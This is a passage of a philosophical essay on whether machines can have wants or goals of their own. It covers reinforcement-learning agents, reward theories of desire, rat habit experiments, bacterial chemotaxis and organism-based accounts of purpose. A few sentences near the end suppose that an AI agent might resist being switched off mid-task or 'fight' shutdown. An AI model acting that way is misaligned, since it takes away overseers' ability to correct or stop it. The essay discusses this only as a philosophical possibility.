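A thermostat doesn't qualify because it hasn't learned anything. It has a state that indicates cold and switches on the heater, but the manufacturer made that connection. Dretske thought the same about the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season, but the plant didn't learn to change colour in response. Dennett asked why learning should matter if evolution or a designer can set up the same arrangement. Saying that thermostats would otherwise count is a weak answer, since whether they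 count is part of the dispute. Butlin mentions a better answer, that an agent needs some independence from what its designer knew, but he doesn't try to settle the question.

In 1993 Dretske concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing comes from a designer. This is strange, because his *Explaining Behavior* had already discussed artificial networks that learn. If machines can learn, the more pressing problem is that too many of them may meet his conditions.

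### A classifier and a game player

Butlin's example of a machine that shouldn't count is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its developers used supervised learning, which means training a system on examples labelled with the right answers. AlexNet gave a probability for each category a picture might belong to, and an algorithm then adjusted the connections in its network to make the right answer more likely next time. After enough training, pictures of pandas would produce a characteristic pattern of activity inside the network, which would cause the answer "panda". The training preserved that connection because the pattern occurred when the picture showed a panda. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for acting on a belief, just as the bird does, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

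Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward signal adjusts the system's behaviour. DQN received the pixels on the screen, chose a joystick move, and received any change in the score as its reward. The reward did not indicate which move would have been right. DQN's moves also affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answer about one picture did not affect which picture came next. To score well, DQN had to learn moves that gained no points immediately but led to situations where it could gain many.

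It did this with a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The program then adds a fraction of the error to Q(s, a).

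Suppose a ladder in a game leads to a room full of treasure. Once the program has found the treasure, it gives a high value to picking it up. The next time it climbs the ladder, it scores nothing, but the error is positive because it has reached a better situation than it expected, so it raises the value of climbing. Over many games, it also raises the value of the earlier moves that led to the ladder.

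Butlin argues that this makes DQN an agent with goals. On his account, an agent must have learned to produce its outputs because they contribute to reward over a series of interactions. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not usually an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A program that plans a route using a map supplied by its programmer isn't one either, because it has learned nothing. Butlin also excludes language models trained only to predict the next word. He includes programs that have finished learning, because their past learning still explains what they do.

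His account also helps with another problem for Dretske. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that even if Dretske can explain single behaviours, he has trouble explaining long sequences in which the steps only make sense if the goal will be reached. Climbing a ladder to get treasure is one such sequence, and Q-learning explains how a program could come to do it. However, the program must have climbed the ladder and found the treasure before, whereas people often carry out long plans they have never tried.

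The sharpest disagreement with the pattern view comes when one program copies another. Suppose engineers find out what DQN would do in every situation, then use supervised learning to train a second program to do the same. On the pattern view, the two programs have the same goals, since no observer could tell their behaviour apart. Butlin holds that only the original is an agent, because the effects of its moves shaped its learning, while the copy learned from a list of right answers.

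By the same reasoning, an exact replica of a living person that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first. Butlin accepts this, but people who find it hard to believe have a reason to look for an account that depends on what an inner state does now, not on its history.

### Wants as rewards

The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly define a want by its effect on learning. Tan defends their theory in *Can machines have desires?* and applies it to a computer program. When Nora wants tea, she tends to act to get it, tends to enjoy it when she gets it, and treats it as a reward. According to the reward theory, only treating tea as a reward makes her state a want, and the action and enjoyment are the want's usual effects.

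Here, something is a reward for a creature if representing it as having happened helps produce a learning signal, which strengthens whatever led to the reward. To want tea is to represent tea in a way that makes it a reward in this technical sense.

Tan gives separate arguments against defining wants by action and by pleasure. The argument about action uses the philosopher Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that can't move but feel hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. It seems natural to say that they want sunshine, although they aren't disposed to do anything about it. Tan answers the objection that they only wish for it by arguing that a wish can become a want when a person discovers she can do something about it, and that this discovery changes her beliefs, not her attitude.

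Tan's argument about pleasure relies on a 1991 study of heroin addicts in hospital, who could earn a dose of morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which subjects in a separate study rated as worthless, but not for salt water. Tan concludes that the dose was a reward even though it gave no pleasure. The evidence is suggestive, but people can fail to notice or report a slight pleasure, and the ratings came from a different study.

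In mammals the learning signal seems to depend on dopamine, a chemical released by cells in the middle of the brain. Tan describes an experiment in which researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated these cells. The hearing areas of the rats' brains reorganised to respond better to that tone, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there. The same cells also affect pleasure and movement, and patients who lose them to Parkinson's disease can become completely paralysed. Tan argues that reward is essentially the learning signal, because that signal explains reward's other effects, much as being H₂O explains why water is colourless and drinkable.

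That last step is open to question, because the fact that one group of cells affects learning, pleasure and movement doesn't show that learning is the basic effect. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued in 1998 that dopamine makes rewards attractive, and that animals don't need it to enjoy rewards or learn about them. If they are right, the evidence about dopamine fits a theory that ties wanting to motivation at least as well as it fits the reward theory.

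### Does a pole-balancing program want anything?

Tan's program has to balance a pole hinged to the top of a cart by moving the cart back and forth along a track. It is an actor-critic program, in which one part (the actor) chooses the moves and another (the critic) estimates how much reward each move will bring. After every move the critic calculates an error, which in Tan's simplified description is δ = r − V, where r is the actual reward and V is the estimated reward. If V is 0.6 and r is 1, the error is 0.4. The critic then raises its estimate for that move, and the actor becomes more likely to make it the next time the pole leans the same way.

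The reward theory requires the program to represent something as a reward, so Tan has to show that these numbers represent anything. The labels that programmers give them don't prove this, so Tan relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of representation. According to Shea, a system has to bring about an outcome reliably in varied circumstances, and some process such as learning has to explain why it does. Its inner states must also correlate with something relevant, and the system must succeed by exploiting that correlation. The trained program keeps the pole up whichever way it leans, because it learned from feedback. Adjusting V by δ helps only because δ tracks the gap between the expected reward and the actual one. Tan concludes that if the reward theory is right, the program can plausibly be said to have desires.

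Many people would conclude instead that the theory's requirements for wanting are too easy to meet. A few dozen lines of code are enough to balance a pole. A program that learns which of two headlines attracts more clicks also compares the reward it expected with the reward it got, and adjusts its choices. If this is enough for wanting, many websites contain a program that wants clicks. Butlin could exclude the headline program because its choices don't change the situation it faces next, but the reward theory doesn't require that they do.

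A defender can reply that the theory is more demanding than it looks. Thermostats don't meet its requirements because they don't learn, and AlexNet probably doesn't because it learns from correct answers rather than rewards. A system must also represent the thing it wants. In many reinforcement learning programs that balance a pole, separate code checks whether the pole is upright and sends the learner a number. The learner may never represent the upright pole as rewarding, so it is unclear whether it wants the pole to stay up, wants the number, or wants nothing.

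The defender could also accept that the pole balancer has a very simple want. I think the more interesting question would then be whether a machine could want something the way Nora wants tea, and the pole balancer's want tells us little about that.

The theory also has trouble with programs that have stopped learning. Developers often switch learning off once a program performs well enough. If they did this to the pole balancer, it would go on balancing, but nothing would act as a reward for it any more, so it would seem to lose its want without any change in its behaviour. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) holds that to desire something is to predict that it will be rewarding, rather than to treat it as a reward when it arrives. On this version, a program that has stopped learning could keep its wants as long as its stored predictions still guided what it did.

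### Actions and habits in rats

A creature can predict reward in two ways. It might have learned only that pressing a lever tends to go well, or it might have learned that pressing it produces a certain food and that the food is good. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that can be used to distinguish between the two.

Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. A second kind arrived from time to time whatever the rats did. The researchers then took the lever away and gave some rats the pellets they had worked for, followed by an injection of lithium chloride. The injection made these rats ill, and they came to dislike those pellets. Other rats went through the same procedure with the free pellets. Finally, the researchers gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

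The test left out the food so that the rats had to rely on what they already knew. If a rat had pressed the lever and received a pellet it now disliked, it could have learned during the test that pressing had become a bad idea. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed less than the rats that had learned to dislike the free ones. The first group seems to have combined two facts learned separately, that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets were now bad.

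More training can remove this effect. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing with rats that had earned 500. Making the pellets unpleasant reduced pressing in the first group, but the second group still pressed about as much as rats that had no aversion to the pellets. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual.

The result applies only to particular actions. A rat that has pressed the lever 500 times still wants other things and will act to get them. But wanting these pellets can't explain why it presses the lever now, because it no longer wants them.

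### The same test for two programs

The two groups of rats correspond roughly to two kinds of reinforcement learning program that Butlin describes. DQN stores the values of actions. R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, stores predictions of which situation each action will lead to and how much reward is available there. It then looks several steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence of actions.

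In this example, a room has two doors. The left door leads to cheese and the right door leads to nuts. Eating the cheese brings a reward of 10 and eating the nuts brings 6. Both programs count a reward that comes one step later at 90% of its value.

After plenty of practice, the first program has stored a value of 10 for eating the cheese and 6 for eating the nuts. It has also stored 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the left door and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for the right door. The second program has stored that the left door leads to cheese, worth 10, and the right door leads to nuts, worth 6. It calculates the 9 and the 5.4 each time it chooses. Both programs go left because the left door has the higher value.

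An experimenter now spoils the cheese, so that eating it brings a reward of −5. She puts each program directly into the cheese room, where it can only eat, and leaves it there until it learns the new value. She then returns it to the room with the doors.

The first program has changed its value for eating the cheese to −5. But it hasn't been through the left door since the cheese went bad, so its stored value for that door is still 9, and it goes left again. It calculates an error for the door only when it goes through, and that error is 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 9 = −13.5. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, the door's value falls to 7.65 after one trip, about 6.44 after two and about 5.34 after three. This is less than the right door's value of 5.4, so the program goes right on its fourth trip.

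The second program goes right on its first trip. It still predicts that the left door leads to cheese, but it now counts the cheese as −5, so the left door scores −4.5 and the right door scores 5.4.

The first program is slow to change because a single number combines what it has learned about the door with how much it values the cheese. That number, 9, doesn't show that the cheese is what makes the left door good, so learning about the cheese on its own doesn't change the number. The second program stores the two separately, much as Nora has one state about where the tea is and another that makes her want it. If wants explain actions by combining with beliefs, the second program is a much better candidate for having wants. Butlin counts both programs as agents, but says his account isn't meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit.

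Passing the test shows that a system has used information about outcomes at some point, but not that it looked ahead when it made the choice. A program that stores the values of actions could pass by replaying its memory of the left door before it next had to choose, and DQN did learn by replaying stored experience.

A defender of the pattern view could accept this example, because the two programs eventually behave differently. But only someone who looked inside them could have predicted the difference, as with the driver who memorised the turns and the one who learned the map.

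### Must a want involve feeling?

As far as anyone knows, neither program feels anything about the cheese. For some people, that is enough to show that neither wants it. In a 1949 lecture, the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, or be angry or depressed "when it cannot get what it wants". He meant real feeling, and dismissed merely signalling it as an easy contrivance.

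In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied that Jefferson's demand, taken strictly, means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By that standard, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks either. People usually adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks, instead of arguing about it. Turing then imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep giving sensible answers.

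Turing's reply works well against a demand for certainty, but less well against the claim that feeling is part of wanting, because that claim could be true even if nobody could check it. Turing said he did not want to give the impression that there is no mystery about consciousness.

Farr's *Who Wants?* rejects the comparison with other people, arguing that behaviour is evidence of wanting only if its source resembles us. This argument has some force, because the polite convention isn't arbitrary. Each of us knows from our own case what lies behind asking for a drink, and other people have bodies and brains like ours. A program that prints the same request might have nothing similar behind it.

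It is hard to say which resemblances matter. A waxwork looks more like a person than an octopus does, but the octopus is surely more likely to want something. Butlin points out that scientists now widely use ideas from reinforcement learning to explain how people and animals learn values and choose actions. If wanting depends on that kind of learning, some programs already resemble us in the relevant way. If it depends on feeling, we would need to know which physical features produce feeling, and nobody knows that. So we can't use Farr's principle to judge whether a machine wants things until we have decided what a want is.

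Berridge's experiments bear more directly on what feeling contributes. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated part of the hypothalamus in rats, which made them seek out and eat food. But the rats did not show the usual signs of enjoying a taste, which are rhythmically sticking out their tongues and licking their paws. Human babies and other primates react similarly to tastes they enjoy. Tan also reports the reverse case, in which rats with severe damage to their dopamine cells still seemed to enjoy sugar. Berridge concluded that wanting and liking are different processes. He calls wanting "incentive salience", meaning that it makes a thing attractive whether or not the thing gives pleasure.

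These findings count strongly against the idea that to want something is just to be disposed to enjoy it. They don't show that wanting involves no feeling, since the rats may have felt an urge to eat without enjoying the food. Liking might also occur without feeling. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that pleasure can be unconscious, citing reward signals about sugar and fat that travel from the gut to the brain. Rats probably feel things, so although an experiment on them can separate wanting from one kind of feeling, it can't show whether something that never felt anything could want.

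Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, takes up that last question by distinguishing two senses of "want". In 1990 President George H. W. Bush explained why he had accepted some of his opponents' budget demands by saying, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to." He had what Mogensen calls a behavioural desire to accept them, because he was motivated to do it and did it. He lacked what Mogensen calls an attitudinal desire, because the prospect didn't appeal to him at all. Mogensen argues that attitudinal desire involves a positive emotion about the thing desired, or at least a disposition to have one.

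Most philosophers accept that behavioural desires needn't be conscious. Someone can want for months to finish a series of novels while hardly ever thinking about it. There are good arguments that even companies have behavioural desires, although few people think companies feel anything. Attitudinal desire seems more likely to need consciousness, because emotions usually involve feeling.

Mogensen replies that emotions may also be unconscious. A driver fighting to control a skidding car may realise how frightened she was only afterwards, when she sees the marks of her fingernails in the steering wheel. Berridge and the psychologist Piotr Winkielman found something similar in the laboratory. They showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a lemon-lime drink. The faces made no difference to how people said they felt, but affected how much the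 thirsty ones poured and drank.

Critics suggest that these people did have a conscious feeling, but one too slight or brief to report. Even if they didn't, they were conscious people with one unconscious reaction, so it takes a further argument to get from them to a machine that is never conscious. Mogensen thinks our best theories of emotion may provide one, because the functions they assign to emotion, such as registering changes in the body and tracking danger or loss, don't obviously require consciousness. He claims only that the possibility deserves at least modest credence.

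He is much more confident that attitudinal desire needs something like emotion, whether or not it is conscious. David Chalmers has imagined philosophical Vulcans, conscious creatures with serious intellectual and moral goals who never feel pleasure or suffering. If they had no emotions of any kind, they could have behavioural desires but not attitudinal ones.

Several theories hold that emotions essentially involve monitoring one's own bodily states, such as a racing heart. If that is right, a program with no body, and nothing that works like one, could also be motivated to do things without any of them appealing to it. Mogensen also takes seriously the worry that these theories describe only how emotions arise in animals' brains, and don't explain what an emotion would have to be in a machine.

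## Organisms, machines and goals of one's own

Emotion aside, a body might matter to wanting because a living thing has to keep finding energy and avoiding damage to go on existing. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. A thermostat has nothing comparable to lose. Several philosophers and biologists conclude that only living things, or machines that resemble them in this respect, can really want anything. They often distinguish a system's own goals from given goals, which exist only because a designer or user set them.

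The bacterium *E. coli* is a good test of this idea. Biologists know in detail how it finds food, and its steering is not much more complicated than a thermostat's switch.

### How a bacterium climbs a sugar gradient

An *E. coli* cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, too short to reliably compare the sugar levels at its front and back. Instead, it steers by comparing the sugar level around it now with the level a few seconds ago.

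The cell swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases turn anticlockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell forwards in a fairly straight run, which typically lasts about a second. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, roughly random direction. The cell can't turn towards sugar and can only change how soon it tumbles.

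A short chain of reactions controls when the cell tumbles. Receptors on its surface regulate an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY. The phosphate-carrying CheY drifts to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When sugar reaches the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell swims for longer before it tumbles.

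Without a chemical memory, a cell in a sugary place would rarely tumble, even while swimming out of it. The memory consists of small tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors. One enzyme adds them steadily, and another removes them, working faster when CheA is active. The tags make CheA more active, which offsets the effect of the sugar. When the sugar rises, CheA becomes less active, so tags build up, and after a few seconds CheA returns to its usual activity even though the sugar is still high. The number of tags reflects how much sugar there was a few seconds ago, and CheA's activity depends on how the present level compares with that.

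In the simplest mathematical model, the number of tags, m, changes at the rate

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

Here a is CheA's activity, a₀ is its usual activity, and k sets how fast the tags respond. The number of tags stops changing only when a equals a₀, however much sugar there is. The bacterium therefore contains something like a thermostat for its own tendency to tumble.

In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, compares chemical concentrations over time, not across space. They suddenly mixed the cells into a solution with more of an attractive chemical. The concentration was the same everywhere, so there was no gradient to climb. The cells still swam smoothly, as if climbing one, and then gradually returned to their usual mixture of runs and tumbles.

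A small difference in the length of runs is enough to move a cell towards food. Suppose it swims at 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second, and that runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds while runs down it last 1 second. If we ignore tumbles and sideways runs, the cell moves 37.5 micrometres up the gradient and 25 back down with one run each way. It gains 12.5 micrometres in 2.5 seconds, or 5 micrometres a second, which is two or three times its own length each second.

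### What a thermostat lacks

The bacterium and the thermostat both have goals, and both show some persistence and plasticity. The bacterium has a memory and an ordinary thermostat doesn't, but hardly anyone thinks this difference is decisive. An engineer could easily build a wheeled robot that finds a lamp the way the bacterium finds sugar, by driving straight while its light reading is rising and turning at random when it isn't.

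People who think that the bacterium wants something, and the thermostat does not, usually point to what the steering is for. The bacterium will starve if it keeps failing to find food, but a cold room does the thermostat no harm. The bacterium uses the sugar it finds to build and repair itself, including the receptors and motors it needs to find more. Nobody gave it the goal of finding sugar, whereas a householder set the thermostat's dial.

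The risk of starving can't be decisive on its own. Suppose somebody attaches an explosive to a thermostat that destroys it if the room falls below 60°F. The thermostat's existence now depends on keeping the room warm, but it seems no more plausible than before that it wants to. A defender of the organism view can reply that the danger has nothing to do with how the thermostat works, whereas a bacterium's own activity keeps it in existence.

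Even in the bacterium, though, steering is less closely tied to survival than it appears. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* mutants that couldn't use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. He also found chemicals that normal cells use readily but that don't attract them. The receptors respond to certain molecules whether or not those molecules benefit the cell. *E. coli* does have another receptor that responds to the state of its energy supply, so its needs have some direct influence on where it goes. But the mutants are an awkward case for the idea that a bacterium's stake in surviving explains what it wants, because they pursue galactose and get nothing from it.

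### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic version of the organism view in a critique of Wiener and his colleagues, included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He accused them of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A target-seeking torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it. Jonas thought that the feedback between its sensors and rudder explained only how it gets to the ship, and didn't give it any reason of its own to go there.

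Jonas thought that animals have such a reason because metabolism gives them needs. The matter in a living body is always changing, as the body takes in food and gets rid of waste. The way the matter is organised lasts, but only as long as this exchange continues. A torpedo exists just as much in storage as when it is pursuing a ship, whereas an organism that stops altogether is dead or soon will be. Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned with its own existence, and that its other concerns grow from this one.

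The weak point in Jonas's argument is the step from having to keep going to being concerned about it. A candle flame also has to keep going. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and the matter in it changes constantly, but nobody thinks the flame cares whether it goes out. Jonas would answer that a flame is far simpler than an organism and does nothing to find more wax. That is true, but the robot that looks for a lamp also acts to reach its target. To argue that having to keep going and acting to reach a target together amount to concern, Jonas relied partly on our own experience. He held that we recognise concern in other organisms because we are living bodies and feel it ourselves. This is persuasive for dogs but much less so for bacteria.

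### Boden on why computers don't care

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher who wrote about AI for decades, combined an argument about needs with one about where goals come from. In *Robot says* (2018), she compares AI systems with a character in a Henry James story who discovers that nobody has ever really mattered to him. He is strange among people, but Boden thinks nothing matters to any AI system. The blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) quotes the main steps of her argument and replies to them.

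Boden starts from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of human needs, which runs from food and shelter through love and respect to fulfilling one's potential. What people care about is ultimately grounded in these needs, but the connection can be indirect. A man queuing for a loaf of rye bread may be hungry. He may also want to impress a guest with cucumber sandwiches, test the bread for poison, paint it, or use it in a religious ritual. In Boden's view, computers have no needs to ground such goals, because only things that exist autonomously, meaning living organisms, have needs. A program doesn't require respect or company to work well.

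She adds that some person's goals can always explain why a computer is following any goals at all, so she holds users and manufacturers responsible for what AI systems do.

Boden's critic accepts that needing and caring are different, but asks what prevents a machine from doing either. The critic argues that if people are physical systems too, calling machines artefacts isn't enough to show that they can't. Boden accuses the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems would try to preserve themselves, of assuming that they can care about their goals, but her critic accuses her of assuming the opposite.

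Some computer scientists agree with the point about where goals come from. Robin Hill, writing for Communications of the ACM, says that the apparent will of a neural network is a sign of the will of the people who made it. Hill looks for a place where a want could arise in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine consists of symbols on a tape, a set of internal states and a table of rules. A goal could be on the tape or in the rules, but that leaves the question of how it got there. Hill argues that it couldn't have come from a random error, because wanting is deliberate.

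The argument that a want can't have a random origin is too broad, because it would also rule out wants in bacteria and people. A search through *E. coli* turns up receptors, enzymes and motors, which arose through random mutations that natural selection preserved.

AI agents make the argument about origins harder to apply, because they produce many goals that nobody gave them. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes these agents as able to represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. *Do AI Agents Have Minds?* (2026) argues instead that the sub-goals an AI generates are meaningless apart from human aims.

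Suppose Nora asks an agent to book her a train to Leeds. It adopts the sub-goal of finding out when her meeting starts, although she never mentioned the meeting. The agent came up with this sub-goal, but the sub-goal has a point only because Nora wants to get to Leeds. If she calls off the trip, a good agent will drop the sub-goal too. So generating a goal isn't enough to make it the agent's own in the sense that matters to Boden.

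But "meaningless" goes too far. If Nora calls off the trip and the agent doesn't get the message, it will go on looking for the time of the meeting. The sub-goal still explains what the agent is doing, even though it no longer serves anything that anyone wants. People's sub-goals also depend on further goals. Nora looks for the kettle only because she wants tea. Boden needs to show that a person's series of goals, unlike the agent's, ends in something that nobody gave the person.

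### Goals in a system that maintains itself

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama offer an account of where that series ends, and it doesn't rely on feeling. They want to explain how behaviour can succeed or fail by the system's own standards, not only by an observer's.

On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on its doing so, and the heart depends on them in turn. The standard for how the heart should work comes from how the organism works now, not from natural selection. An advantage of this view is that if a person formed by chance in a swamp, her heart would have a function from the start, even though it has no history.

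Barandiaran and Rama then apply the same idea to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because repeating an action strengthens the connections in the brain and muscles that make a person do it again. They compare a single habit to a parasite. But many habits that depend on one another form an organisation that can do well or badly, and an action can help to maintain that organisation or disrupt it.

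On this account, a goal is a temporary state that organises these habits. When Nora wants tea, the goal organises her walking, reaching and pouring, each of which she could do for other reasons. Barandiaran and Rama list three requirements for behaviour that is genuinely directed at a goal. The system has to begin the action in relation to the goal, adjust or try another way when something interferes, and finish in a way that makes sense, by recognising success, persisting, or giving up for a reason.

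Barandiaran and Rama test this on a mistake that babies make. An adult hides a toy several times in one place, A, and the baby finds it there. The adult then hides it in another place, B, while the baby watches, and many babies under about a year old still reach for A. An observer can see that this is a mistake, but it is less obvious that it is one by the baby's own standard. Barandiaran and Rama argue that it is, because the baby's habit of reaching towards A conflicts with its goal of getting the toy.

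This account handles one serious objection to the organism view better than Jonas's does. The objection is that many wants have nothing to do with survival. A hunger striker wants a change in the law more than she wants food, and a mathematician may neglect his health for years to prove a theorem. Such wants would be hard to explain if all wants came from the need to stay alive. Barandiaran and Rama can say that these wants belong to a way of life made up of habits and projects. That way of life has its own needs if it is to continue, and they can conflict with the body's.

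The same move makes it harder to exclude machines. A chess program begins a game, changes its plan when its opponent does something awkward, and stops at checkmate, so it seems to meet the three requirements taken alone. But it lacks an organisation that its play sustains. A program with fixed settings is unchanged after losing a thousand games. Most language model agents are similar, since carrying out a task doesn't change the underlying model. But a robot that kept learning, and whose habits came to depend on one another, might have something at stake in its behaviour without being alive. Barandiaran and Rama treat the organisation of behaviour as resting on a living body, but it isn't clear that their argument depends on this.

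### Must the parts care too?

Another proposal, from *Desire homuncularism*, is that a complex desire about the world has to consist of simpler desires. (A homunculus is a little person inside the head.) It builds on a suggestion Dennett made late in his career, in a 2017 book, that a genuine mind needs an architecture he hadn't previously thought necessary, made of parts that themselves have simple forms of agency and caring.

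The essay compares a typical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation's employees serve its goal of profit, which stays the same when one of them is replaced. The club's goals are a compromise among what its members want, so they shift when members join or leave. A brain would be like the club, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, would be like the corporation.

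*Desire homuncularism* also argues that shared goals of this kind are more firmly about the world. Someone could make a corporation's profits appear to rise by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to fool a club she would have to fool each member about something different. This is relevant to the doubt about whether the pole-balancing program wants the upright pole or only a number, because a system with many partly independent wants would be harder to satisfy with faked results.

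This is a good reason to think such systems have richer goals, but it doesn't show that their parts must care. An engineer could give a robot twenty separate checks on whether the pole was upright, and the robot would be hard to fool even if none of the checks cared about anything.

If anything that cares had to be made of parts that care, those parts would need caring parts of their own, and the series would never end. The essay follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who traces the simplest purposes to pairs of physical processes that would each soon run down alone but last longer together because each constrains the other. So caring eventually comes from things that don't care. If that can happen among molecules, one would need a further argument to show that it can't happen at a higher level, among the parts of a computer.

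The essay suggests that an AI indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool and safer to shut down, while one that really cared would be more likely to fight. This is doubtful given the essay's own example, because corporations, which on its account don't care about their goals, often defend their profits more stubbornly than clubs defend their aims. The essay finds some truth in the popular idea that AI can't have a mind because it is "just programmed" and "not alive", but it allows that a machine could care, since caring, on its account, requires a pattern of organisation that something non-biological could have.

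### The survival machine

Dennett's best-known argument about given goals dates from 1987, long before that change of mind. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to be frozen in a capsule for about four hundred years. The capsule needs protection and a supply of energy. You could build it into a fixed site with water and sunlight, but then it couldn't move if the site became dangerous. So you put it inside a large robot that can travel, look for energy and get away from threats.

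You will be asleep, so you can't give the robot instructions. It has to work out its own sub-goals from what it finds, and it will meet other people's robots, which may compete or cooperate with it. Some of its projects may last a century. It may misjudge things, or another robot may talk it into a plan that destroys both it and you. But all its goals seem to come from yours, because you built it to keep you alive.

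Dennett then points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins had described human bodies and brains in the same way, as machines that natural selection shaped to carry genes into the future. We do many things that don't help our genes, just as the robot does things that don't help you. If the robot's goals are not really its own because of how it got them, then ours aren't either. A reader commenting on *Three rules for any article on AI* likewise argues that nobody chose to feel hunger, any more than a heat-seeking missile chose to seek heat.

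One answer is that a robot gets its goals from someone who already had a goal, whereas we got ours from genes, which are molecules and don't want anything. This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much. If it did, an identical robot that came into existence by accident would have goals of its own, even though it did exactly what the first robot does. The answer also implies that a process with no aims can produce something that has them, so an engineer might produce real wants by setting up such a process.

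The organism view has a better answer, that whose goal it is depends on how the system keeps itself going now, not on where the goal came from. Since the late 1970s, biologists have engineered *E. coli* to make human insulin. These bacteria serve a company's purpose, but they still take in sugar and use it to maintain themselves. Anyone who thinks that ordinary *E. coli* has a goal of its own should say the same about the engineered bacteria.

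This answer protects human goals from Dennett's argument, but accepting it means giving up half of Boden's case, because "somebody programmed it" is no longer a reason to deny that a machine has goals of its own. Dennett's robot is also not much like a thermostat, since it has to find energy and avoid damage for four centuries with nobody to look after it. If it also had to repair itself and make the parts it used for repairs, the organism view would offer little reason to say that only the sleeper had anything at stake.

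### A machine that had to maintain itself

No sharp line separates such a machine from ordinary ones. A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its charger when its battery is low. This looks like hunger, but if the robot doesn't reach the charger, somebody can charge it a month later and it will work as before. In a laptop, a program running on the processor controls the fan that stops the processor from overheating, so the program helps preserve the processor it runs on. Few people would say that the laptop wants to stay cool. It does nothing to make its processor or its fan, and it maintains itself in only this one respect.

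A machine at the far end would take materials from its surroundings and use them to replace all its parts, including the parts that did the replacing, and it would fall apart if it stopped. It would fit Jonas's description of an organism in almost everything except its chemistry. Boden says that needs can't sensibly belong to artefacts because they belong to things that exist autonomously. This artefact would exist autonomously, so the natural conclusion is that it would have needs. It would still be difficult to say whether it cared about them, as it was for Jonas with the bacterium.

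Harvey (2024) argues that AI developers have overwhelmingly built tools for people to use, with no motivations of their own, and regrets that the field hasn't recognised the alternative that research on artificial life suggests. He concludes that if robots did become a danger to humanity, their human users might be entirely to blame, since the robots "could not care less".

An AI agent might still protect itself because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. On the organism view, survival would then be a sub-goal rather than a need, and the agent would give it up if being switched off served the task better. For an organism, at least in Jonas's account, survival comes first and other goals grow from it. The difference matters a great deal for whether the agent has anything at stake, but the agent may resist being switched off halfway through a task in either case.

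### Guidance by a larger field

McShea and Babcock reject the assumption that the important difference is between living and non-living things. They give the same explanation for a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship and a bacterium that climbs towards food. The sound spreads through the water around the torpedo, and the food gradient surrounds the bacterium, so wherever either one strays, the sound or the gradient can guide it back. They call this surrounding structure a field and their account field theory.

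Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, give the example of dung beetles. After making a ball of dung, a beetle rolls it away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Researchers found that the beetles steer by the Milky Way. Beetles wearing small shields that hid the sky lost their way, while those that could see it kept straight. An explanation of only the beetle's nerves and legs would leave out the Milky Way, which keeps the beetle on course.

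Fields can also be inside an organism. If researchers cut the head and tail off a certain flatworm and alter the electrical state of what remains, it can grow back with a head at each end. It grows two heads again after later cuts, although its genes haven't changed. Babcock and McShea conclude that an electrical field across the worm's body guides the cells within it. They also count people's wants and intentions as fields, since these guide what people do over long periods.

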